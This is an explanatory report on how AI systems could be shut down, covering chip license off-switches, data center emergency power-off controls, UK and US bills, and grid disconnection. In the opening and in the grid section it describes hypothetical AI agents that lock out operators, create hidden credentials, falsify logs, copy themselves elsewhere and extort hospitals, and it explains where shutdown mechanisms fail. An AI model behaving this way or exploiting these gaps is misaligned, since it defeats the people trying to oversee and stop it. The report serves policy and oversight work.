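*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, July 29, 2026) attacks the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. Its duties therefore fall on developers, not chip makers. The article opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. That scenario is a good reason to doubt a switch that depends on those passwords, but a weaker argument against a chip that stops when its license runs out, because nobody has to log in to stop it.

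Proponents reply that the objection describes a bad design. CNAS says that its licenses would need neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door, and that the mechanism belongs mainly on data center AI chips. That would presumably exempt most of the scanners and game consoles on NVIDIA's list. CNAS (2024) also says that hardware controls vary widely in quality, and gives as a good example Apple's Secure Enclave, a module that lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on iPhones and MacBooks.

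Apple's module is a weak precedent for an off-switch, though. It shows that a company can put a trustworthy security component in millions of devices, but it exists to protect the device's user. An operating license gives someone other than the user the power to stop the device, and NVIDIA objects to that power. Reber compares it to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

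Petrie responds more directly to the objection about single points of failure. Thousands of blocks protect each chip, several parties can share control of the licensing keys, and different batches of chips can use different keys. These measures would limit the damage from any one breach. But all the blocks on a chip get their licenses from the same authority, so they don't protect against that authority's mistakes.

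Both sides appeal to defense in depth. Reber uses the term for safeguards that keep a system running when one fails, whereas a shutdown needs safeguards that can still stop it when one fails. Every additional switch that can halt a chip on its own makes a deliberate stop more likely to succeed, but also makes an accidental or malicious stop more likely. Wider coverage increases the amount of computing power that one stop could halt. In the 10-month example, a single authority licensing every new chip could halt 87.5 percent of the world's AI computing power after 30 months.

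### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, is the U.S. bill that comes closest to regulating chips in this way. It is meant to catch advanced chips that buyers divert to countries such as China. The published drafts call for ways of checking where chips are and would not require an off-switch, though CyberScoop's article describes the bill as mandating a kill switch for semiconductors.

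The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable ways to check on exported chips. Inspectors could visit the buyer's site from time to time, an American company could certify that it still controls the chips, or a chip could exchange signals with a trusted server to show roughly where it is. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version in March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes that version as giving the Commerce Department up to a year to require such checks. Rehman objects that the deadline is too long and that "periodic" inspections could give smugglers time to prepare.

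By July, congressional leaders planned to attach the Chip Security Act to the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support on December 3 (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, citing Politico). He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final defense bill, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

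The industry disagrees about whether the tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but its recent conduct fits Foster's account. On November 30 the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for proving a chip's identity and location. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

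Tracking could help a shutdown indirectly, since people can cut the power to a chip only if they know where it is. Some researchers would go further and have a chip stop working when it can't verify its location, an idea Ansari calls "region locking". The published drafts don't require this, and they apply only to exported chips, so the law would not help anyone find or stop a model in an American data center.

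### Who holds the keys

Whoever signs a chip's licenses has the power to stop the AI running on it. CNAS would give that role to the manufacturer or a regulator. In a 2024 paper, Petrie prefers a regulator, because a chip maker might hesitate to refuse its own customers, but would let the manufacturer deliver the licenses. The 2025 paper leaves the choice open and mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement.

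Other governments may not accept any of these arrangements. Most advanced chips depend on a few companies in a few countries, and a remote off-switch would give those countries power over everyone who buys from them. Ansari therefore rates remote disablement as politically speculative, even though the technical obstacles look smaller. The usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is imperfect, because that agency inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent and can't turn them off.

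If every copy of a signing key is destroyed, nobody can issue new licenses and the chips stop permanently. Anyone who steals the key can issue unlimited licenses, which makes the off-switch useless. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, storing keys in specially protected hardware, and requiring several independent parties to sign each license.

Requiring more signatures makes key theft less of a threat but an unintended shutdown more likely. Suppose three regulators each hold a key. If all three must sign, a thief needs all three keys, but one lost key or one uncooperative regulator halts every chip. If any two are enough, the chips can keep running after one key is lost, but a thief needs only two. Petrie's 2024 paper gives two-thirds as a possible threshold.

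The designs also differ in where the chip stores the public key. In the 2024 design it is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with an update if the matching private key were lost or stolen. The manufacturer's signing key then becomes just as sensitive, since anyone who had it could approve firmware with no licensing. The main 2025 design builds the public key permanently into the circuit, which prevents that kind of tampering but makes it much harder to recover from a lost or stolen private key.

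### Performance in an emergency

Server management firmware is the more reliable of the two approaches today, mainly because people already use it every day. It still needs a working network, valid credentials and someone who knows which servers to turn off. A licensed chip would need none of these when it stops. There is no evidence on how often such chips would fail to stop, or would stop by mistake.

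Mistaken stops could be common if the licensing service is unreliable. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. A service that size would become critical infrastructure, and the failures at Google and OpenAI show that a routine change can bring down a large system for hours.

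Longer licenses would keep chips running through a communications failure, but they would also make a deliberate shutdown slower. Petrie suggests licenses valid for days, so that staff have time to restore communications or deliver new licenses by satellite or on a storage device. A chip that has just received a three-day license can therefore run for three days after the authority decides to stop it. With the one-minute permission that Nitzberg describes, the authority could stop a chip almost at once, but any network fault longer than a minute would also stop it. Owners could delay a shutdown further by saving up licenses, so in a 2024 paper Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

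By contrast, a forced shutdown through a management controller takes effect within seconds of the command arriving. For a model on known servers, a license is too slow to be the first response, but it is more useful afterwards because it can keep chips from being used again. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off and needs a license to restart.

Both approaches are reversible in normal use. Staff can turn servers back on remotely, and a chip resumes work when it receives a new license, although the operator then has to reload the model. A shutdown can become permanent if the key is lost, or if a design such as FlexHEG disables the chip after detecting tampering. Restarting requires the authority's cooperation, so a data center that loses power for an ordinary reason could stay down if the licensing service is unavailable.

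How much *tamper resistance* a chip needs depends on who might tamper with it. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-funded private groups and national governments, and argues that no chip needs to withstand all of them perfectly. Breaking the mechanism should cost companies and private groups more than obeying the rules, while tampering by governments should leave traces that inspectors can find. Petrie's 2025 design similarly aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and might not protect every individual chip.

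None of these adversaries is an AI model running on the chip. A model can't open a chip's casing, so it would need human help to carry out the physical attacks that worry these researchers. But it could look for flaws in the firmware or persuade the people who issue licenses to keep renewing them. Embedded blocks would give it less software to attack than a management controller does, but the licensing service would still depend on ordinary computers and staff.

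## Facilities: cutting power inside the data center

A server can't run a model without electricity, whatever the state of its software and firmware. Engineers design data centers to keep running when part of the power supply fails, which makes the electricity harder to cut.

### From the utility feed to the rack

Electricity usually reaches a large data center at thousands or tens of thousands of volts. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (cabinets of heavy breakers that connect, disconnect and redirect current) divides the supply among parts of the building. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, which also keeps a bank of batteries charged. Distribution units send it to rows of racks, and a power strip in each rack feeds the individual servers. Many servers have two power supplies that draw on separate paths through the building, so they keep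 running if one path fails.

Suppose someone opens the breaker on the utility feed and does nothing else. The equipment responds as it would to a blackout. The batteries take over so quickly that the servers don't notice an interruption. Meanwhile, controllers start the generators, and a transfer switch connects the building to them once their output is steady. Typical figures are:

| Source | Takes over after | Lasts for |
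|---|---|---|
| Charge stored in each server's power supply | No delay | Hundredths of a second |
| UPS batteries | Milliseconds or less | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Generators | 10 seconds to a minute | A day or more on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |

To stop the servers, staff therefore have to disconnect the grid, the generators and the batteries on both paths. Some newer racks also contain their own batteries, which can run the servers for a few minutes after a cut further upstream. A site built only for AI training may have less backup than the table shows, because a training run can resume from a checkpoint.

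### Emergency power off

An emergency power off control (EPO), usually a covered button near an exit, combines these steps. Pressing it sends a signal along dedicated wires to open the breakers that feed the room, including those on the UPS output and batteries. The generators may still start, but their current can't reach the servers. Most EPOs cover one room or zone, so stopping a whole building may mean pressing several.

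The button can open the breakers in two ways. With a shunt trip, pressing the button sends current to a small coil that opens the breaker. If the wire to the coil is broken, the button does nothing. With an undervoltage release, the breaker stays closed only while current flows through the coil, so pressing the button cuts the power, and so does a broken wire. Engineers must therefore choose whether a fault prevents a shutdown or causes an unneeded one, as designers of licensed chips must.

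In the United States, the rules for these controls are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states have adopted in some edition. It calls for a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in a computer room or zone, and a similar way to disconnect the room's dedicated cooling. If the room has a UPS, the control must also disconnect the batteries from the equipment they supply. Firefighters must be able to reach the controls easily, because the rule is meant to protect them from live equipment and help them fight fires.

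Operators can lawfully omit the button in two ways. First, they can follow the Code's ordinary wiring rules. Article 645 is optional, and its conditions apply only to operators who want its relaxed wiring rules, for instance for cables under a raised floor. Second, they can use the article's exemption for "critical operations data systems", which need to run continuously for reasons such as public safety, national security or business continuity. To use the exemption, an operator needs an approved procedure for cutting the power, qualified staff always available to carry it out, and fire detection and suppression. Almost any commercial data center could cite business continuity, so a site can comply with the Code and still have no single control that turns off a room.

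Many operators prefer it that way because people press the emergency power-off (EPO) button by mistake. In a 2013 survey of data center staff by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, 48 percent of respondents named "accidental EPO/human error" as a cause of outages at their sites. That category also includes mistakes unrelated to EPO buttons, so the figure is an upper limit for accidental presses. In its 2024 analysis, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, attributed just over half of operators' most recent serious outages to power problems, most commonly failures of uninterruptible power supplies (UPS).

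An emergency power-off (EPO) button can shut down the whole room, and staff at an ordinary business may never need it. Operators who keep one often add covers, alarms or a second button that someone must press at the same time. These measures prevent accidental shutdowns but make an intentional one slightly slower.

### The Strasbourg fire

A 2021 fire at a Strasbourg data center owned by the French hosting company OVHcloud showed how long it can take to cut the power at a site with no general cut-off. The fire started in a power room shortly after midnight on March 10. The first firefighters found electric arcs more than a meter long around the room's outer door, according to the local fire service's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*

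According to a summary of the same report posted to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, the site had no general electrical cut-off device. Staff from the electricity supplier arrived at 1:20 a.m. but "encountered difficulties in cutting off the electricity." Cutting the power took about three hours in total, according to press coverage of the report.

A fire at an OVH data center spread partly because of a delay in making the site electrically safe, according to *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du stockage de données OVH* (2022) by BEA-RI, France's bureau for investigating industrial accidents. Firefighters brought the fire under control at about 10 a.m., after the power was off and a fire boat had arrived. By then it had destroyed one building and four of the 12 rooms in another. The site's lack of a power cut-off was one of several weaknesses. OVH had also chosen not to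 install automatic extinguishers in any of the site's five buildings, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters*.

Nobody at Strasbourg was resisting the power cut, and everyone involved had good reason to hurry. But they had to work around flames and electric arcs, which staff shutting down an AI system would not normally face. The three hours are therefore a poor estimate of how long a planned shutdown would take, but they are good evidence that a utility crew can't quickly improvise a shutdown at an unfamiliar site.

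OVH told the investigators that cutting a data center's power directly affects thousands of customers, and that it was setting up emergency procedures for doing so quickly. BEA-RI recommends working out the procedure with the fire service in advance. Similar planning would help with an AI shutdown, since the people who receive the order may not know the switchgear.

### The South Korean fire

A fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025 started when a lithium-ion battery in the backup power system (UPS) ignited as workers were moving the batteries. Police later found that the crew had switched off the main supply to the UPS but not the separate switches on the battery racks. The batteries were still charged, as they would be after any cut made only at the building's main breaker.

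The fire burned for about 22 hours. It directly damaged 96 government computer systems, and staff turned off another 551 to protect them. Identity checks, postal banking and many other public services stopped working. The government later raised its count of affected systems to 709.

The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, an online storage service where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building. Two weeks after the fire, about 30 percent of the affected systems were running again, and the last returned around the end of the year.

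Fire, smoke and soot caused much of that delay, and a clean power cut would produce none of these. But most of the systems that went down at first were ones staff had turned off as a precaution, and many could not return quickly because they shared equipment or data with systems the fire had damaged. A government that orders a data center to shut down could face a smaller version of this problem if some machines fail to restart.

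### Stopping one rack or one hall

Staff can cut power to part of a data center without turning off the whole building. Some rack power strips let an operator switch individual outlets remotely, and breakers further upstream can disconnect a rack, a row or an entire hall. Cutting power further upstream leaves staff with fewer switches to find but interrupts more unrelated work.

The effect of a partial power cut depends on whether the model is being trained or serving users. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly wait for one another's results, so losing one rack normally interrupts the whole run. The control plane may then restart the run on spare machines. When a model is serving users, each copy needs only a small group of chips. Cutting power to one rack stops the copies there, and the dispatcher sends new requests to copies on other racks.

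A partial cut also requires a reliable record of which racks run the model. In a building where several companies rent space, the owner knows which racks belong to each tenant but generally not which programs they run, and the tenant, who does know, may not know which breakers feed those racks. If nobody can combine this information in time, the safest choice is to cut power to the whole hall.

### Keeping AI apart from other computing

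Cutting power to more of a data center does more collateral damage when AI shares the building with other services. The next row may hold a hospital's records and the network equipment that staff need to manage the shutdown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors housing AI separately for this reason, and suggests a way to tell AI data centers from others. Governments would classify certain processors as AI chips, as US export controls already do, then use company declarations and physical inspections to identify the data centers with few or no AI chips.

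Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose concentrating AI chips in a small number of secure, registered data centers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they rate this idea as "medium" in technological readiness, meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice. They describe shutting down AI that is confined to data centers as "relatively technically straightforward", but doubt that anyone could shut down a system that had spread across personal computers.

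Concentrating AI computing in fewer data centers would give authorities fewer buildings to cover and would spare other services when power is cut. It would also put more AI capacity at risk from each accidental or malicious cut, and it would not help much if developers could easily spread their work out again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run, so cutting power to one site would not necessarily end the run.

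Companies already separate some AI hardware from other servers for commercial reasons. The densest AI racks use far more power than ordinary servers and need liquid cooling, so companies often give them their own halls or buildings. The models that answer everyday requests are harder to separate, because cloud companies run them near customers' data and the other programs that use the models.

### What an abrupt cut does to machines and data

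An abrupt power cut gives programs no time to finish writing their data. It erases the running copy of the model, but the stored weights and checkpoints normally survive.

A power cut is more likely to damage data that a drive is writing at that moment. In *Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault* (2013), Zheng and colleagues repeatedly cut power to 15 solid-state drives while they were in use. Thirteen malfunctioned in some way. Some lost data that they had reported as saved, and one stopped working altogether. Drives for data centers now commonly contain capacitors that hold enough charge to finish a write, so the result probably overstates the risk in a modern facility.

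Google's experience in Belgium gives a better idea of how losing power affects a large cloud service. In August 2015, lightning struck the local grid four times and some storage equipment briefly lost power. About 5 percent of the standard disks in the affected zone had at least one error, but Google put the permanent loss at less than 0.000001 percent of the disk space in use there. Backup systems worked for most of Google's equipment, so a shutdown that cut every power source at once, including batteries, could do more harm.

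Restoring power can be more dangerous than cutting it. In May 2017, British Airways lost a data center near Heathrow when a contractor disconnected its power supply. The airline's parent company said most of the physical damage came from a surge when the power returned in an uncontrolled way. The failure disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers. Operators reduce this risk by reconnecting equipment in stages, starting with cooling, networks and storage. At Strasbourg, OVH had to turn off buildings that the fire had largely spared, and its first schedule for restarting them covered nine days.

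A facility stop is usually reversible, but an operator should expect recovery to take hours or days. Recovery takes longer after an emergency power off (EPO), which skips the orderly shutdown. When the danger isn't immediate, staff can shorten recovery and protect the logs by closing programs before cutting the power.

### The British proposal to switch off data centers

Two members of the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron, have proposed making this kind of stop a legal power of last resort in the UK. Their proposed new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system in wide use.

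The power would apply only in an emergency. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". The clause defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Because a compromise must already exist, the power would not cover a model that seemed dangerous but had not yet affected any network.

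Most of the clause deals with preparation. Data center operators and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, maintain a secure channel to the government and hold regular drills. Failure to comply would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. The clause doesn't specify an EPO or any other switch, so an operator might be able to comply by using a software control, which would have all the weaknesses of that layer.

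Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, proposed an earlier version that placed duties only on data center operators (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Commons held its last debate on the bill on June 16, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and the bill went to the Lords without the clause.

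Antipov (2026) reports in *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр* that the Lords debated their version on September 1 and did not vote on it. The lack of a vote reveals little about its support, since the bill was in Grand Committee, where the Lords don't hold votes. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

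The government opposes the clause. Its spokesperson told the Lords that the bill would already let authorities order a regulated organization to stop using and isolate a dangerous model. She called shutting whole sites too blunt, because AI systems often run across several data centers and countries and a shutdown would disrupt unrelated services. The government also argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

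These arguments are strongest against using the power on a popular commercial model with copies around the world. They are weaker if an agent is attacking networks from one British building, because a local cut would end the attack even if other copies of the model survived. Separating AI from other computing would address the complaint about unrelated services, but the clause doesn't require it.

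Ministers have since looked at other powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on September 4 that they were considering restricting access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the amendment as giving the government broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies. The last-resort clause has not become law.

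### Hard-wired and networked controls

The *reliability* and *tamper resistance* of this layer depend largely on how the order reaches the breakers. A hard-wired emergency power off (EPO) system needs only a button, a circuit and a source of control power. It works when the control plane is down, and nobody can operate it over a network. Its main weakness is that operators seldom test it fully, because a full test would cut power to the room. They can bypass the breakers and test only the button and wiring.

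Many data centers also have a building-management system, a network of computers that monitors and controls cooling and electrical equipment. Some of these systems can open breakers or turn off a UPS remotely. This lets one person stop several halls without walking to them, but the shutdown then depends on networks, passwords and firmware, which a power cut might otherwise avoid. In March 2022, two US government agencies warned that attackers were gaining access to internet-connected UPS devices, often because their owners had never changed the default passwords.

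A breaker opens within a fraction of a second of receiving an order, so the speed of a facility stop depends mostly on people. A hard-wired control requires an authorized person to be on site and able to get into the room. A network failure can keep that person out if the door locks rely on the same network. A networked control doesn't require anyone to go to the room, but it fails if the network is down or an intruder has taken it over.

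Some shutoff equipment is hardwired but still depends on firmware. A button, for example, may have a dedicated wire to a UPS but rely on the UPS's firmware to act on the signal. A person can open a breaker by hand without relying on firmware, but has to know which other power sources still feed the room.

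## The grid: cutting a data center's electricity supply

An electric utility can cut a data center's grid power without entering the building or getting the operator's cooperation. This makes a grid cut a natural last resort when the people running an AI system can't or won't stop it. But a grid cut removes only one of the site's power sources, and US law gives officials no quick way to order one.

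### Who can disconnect a large customer

The local utility cuts the power, because it usually owns the lines and breakers that supply the site. A regional grid operator balances supply and demand across many utilities and can direct them to cut demand, but it seldom owns the equipment. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the Texas grid. State commissions mostly regulate service to retail customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales.

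A large data center often has its own substation, fed by a transmission line, and many sites have two or more lines. To disconnect the site, someone in the utility's control room sends a command over the utility's network to open the breakers on every line. A crew may then open a second switch by hand and lock it so that nobody restores the supply by mistake. If the data center shares a line with other customers, the utility needs a breaker that serves only the data center, or it will cut off those customers too.

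Utilities disconnect customers for reasons such as unpaid bills and dangerous wiring, usually under rules that require notice. The behavior of a customer's software is not among the usual grounds.

A regional grid operator can't simply give itself the authority to curtail data centers. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for connecting data centers and other large customers, as Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The plan included curtailing large customers whose demand wasn't matched by new generation. FERC said this intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

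### How load shedding differs from a shutdown

Grid operators already have an emergency procedure, called load shedding, for cutting off customers. When power plants can't meet demand, the operator tells utilities to disconnect enough customers to restore the balance and prevent a wider blackout. Utilities often rotate these outages among neighborhoods. "Firm load shed" means cutting off customers who normally have a right to uninterrupted service.

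Load shedding only requires demand on the grid to fall, so a data center can help by turning off its servers or by running them on its own generators. Both free the same amount of electricity for others, but switching to generators would not achieve an AI shutdown, which requires the servers to stop.

Most proposals for emergency control over data centers are about load shedding. In August 2026, PJM proposed a procedure that would force data centers onto their backup generators when supply approaches dangerously low levels, according to Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*, relaying Reuters. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities keep the right to reduce or temporarily shut off a data center's energy to protect residents' supply during emergencies such as heatwaves. Both measures could achieve their purpose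 without stopping any of the AI models in the data center.

### The Brown University ladder

In a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published on October 28, 2026, Colgan and colleagues examine whether US authorities could use the grid to stop an AI system. They consider loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous system. They exclude misuse and ordinary breakdowns because officials can give orders to the system's owner in those cases.

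The paper places grid disconnection at the top of a six-rung ladder of responses, as the least precise and most costly:

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm deploying the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks or revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
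| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's owner | Officials miss a connection, or lack suitable legal authority |
| 6 | Disconnect it from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

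The ladder has no rung for switches built into chips. Its fifth rung is a compelled network disconnection. Blocking every path to a site requires action by many private companies, and one missed path may be enough to keep the AI connected, just as one missed power source can keep it running on the sixth rung.

Colgan and colleagues identify four situations in which the lower rungs might fail and officials would want to cut the power. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the AI is operating autonomously. The AI may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Finally, the people responsible may not agree in time that they have lost control. The paper adds that a capable AI could try to cause all four.

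### When officials would want to cut the power

The paper's example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading AI model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented equipment in a shared data center. The model's original developer can use the license to restrict what the firm builds and sells, but it can't shut the agent down because it doesn't control the running agent or the hardware.

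Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials through the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It adapts faster than the victims' defenders can respond, and false logs keep the firm from noticing.

Colgan and colleagues chose a case of moderate danger. In an emergency that threatened civilization, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. If an agent could copy itself elsewhere faster than people could detect it and order a power cut, the cut would probably fail. The paper's argument for a grid cut applies between these extremes, and no one knows how many real incidents would fall there.

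The operator of the shared data center could also cut power to the rented equipment without a court order, if it agreed to. A grid cut is relevant only if the operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised.

### The legal obstacle

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if officials decided tomorrow that they had to cut an AI's power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Without voluntary cooperation, the realistic route is a court order, and the AI might have copied itself to another site by the time a court acted.

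Two federal emergency powers may not cover cutting off a data center's electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity during an emergency. Its wording is about getting electricity to people who need it, so it is an awkward basis for cutting off one customer. Section 215A covers cyberattacks and other threats to the grid itself, and the president must first declare an emergency. It might apply if an AI were attacking power lines, but probably not if the AI were extorting money from hospitals.

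The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The hardware is hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous agent are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

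Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear even who would act, as well as what they would shut off and when they would be justified. The proposal in the House of Lords partly addresses how to carry out a shutdown, since it would require data centers to install shutdown equipment and hold drills.

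Congress could remove the legal delay by passing a statute, with no physical changes to the grid. Even then, an order to cut power would take time to shut down any site with working generators.

### What happens when data centers lose the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, has had three large transfers to backup power since 2024. In each case, the data centers' own equipment disconnected them in response to a disturbance.

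*Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) describes an incident in 2024. It was published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment at both ends repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six short faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 thousandths of a second, but each pulled the local voltage down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

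The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand, all of it from data centers, though utility equipment didn't disconnect any of them. Many of the data centers had controls that counted voltage dips. These typically switched a site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. About 1,260 MW of the demand dropped off at the third dip and didn't return for hours.

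A similar transfer of about 1,500 MW followed on February 17, 2025. The largest came on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line out of service. PJM reports that about 3,000 MW of data center demand left the grid at first, which raised the voltage and caused about 1,100 MW more to leave. Total demand across PJM's region fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 percent.

These reports measure electricity use, so they don't show whether every program kept running. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by the Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, says that in such an event a data center normally switches to backup power and keeps computing "without dropping a transaction." The Virginia events are strong evidence that backup power can supply a large group of data centers after a sudden loss of grid power, and in 2024 it did so for hours.

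On April 28, 2025, a blackout that began shortly after midday cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Most customers had electricity again by the next morning. Large data centers generally kept running on batteries and generators, but many people lost internet access because home routers had no backup and the batteries in mobile-phone towers ran down. A regional blackout can therefore cut users off from a model that is still running, and it may also cut off the staff who would need to stop it remotely.

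In a longer cut, the amount of stored generator fuel determines how long the servers can run. The Uptime Institute's standards call for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one to three days without deliveries. If nobody interferes with the generators, officials who disconnect a typical site can expect the servers to keep running for days.

A grid cut would work much faster at a site with little backup, which may include some AI training centers.

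### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas already requires equipment that can disconnect large customers from the grid. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* (2025) describes Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, as letting the grid operator remotely disconnect data centers. People call this a "kill switch," according to the article, but the law is narrower than that name suggests.

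The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to have a way to curtail certain large customers during firm load shed, and to install any necessary equipment before connecting them. Legislators wanted to avoid a repeat of Winter Storm Uri, the February 2021 freeze in which at least 246 people died and millions of households lost power while some industrial sites kept theirs.

The requirement covers customers who connected after December 31, 2025 and take power at transmission voltage. It exempts certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities. The text doesn't specify remote control, although equipment that a utility can operate from its control room would be an obvious way to comply. Utility Dive reports that the mandatory program applies only above 75 MW, but the section of the law on that program sets no such minimum. The 75 MW figure appears in the law's connection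 standards and in a separate voluntary program, which pays large customers to reduce demand and gives them at least 24 hours' notice.

Senate Bill 6 addresses backup power only by providing for its use. In an energy emergency, once ERCOT has exhausted most of its other options, it can have utilities require large customers with enough on-site generation to either run their generators or reduce their demand. A data center can therefore comply by running its generators, which lets it keep all its servers on.

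The law also doesn't mention dangerous AI, so a utility could not use its load-shedding duty to justify disconnecting a misbehaving agent when electricity is plentiful. Newer sites in Texas will still have a tested physical means of disconnection, which is the part of a grid stop that takes longest to install. The law doesn't require existing data centers to have this equipment.

Even this limited power to disconnect data centers worries the industry. Inside Climate News reports concern that a disconnection could affect data centers that support health care, emergency services and banking. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG Energy told Utility Dive that advance warning was essential for the voluntary program because the sites contain sensitive equipment worth billions of dollars. An AI emergency might leave no time for a warning, and a warning could also alert the AI.

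### Data centers with their own power plants

Some developers plan to run their data centers mainly on power plants they build themselves, because a grid connection can take years. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the research firm Occam Edge was tracking 12 such projects in July, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts (GW).

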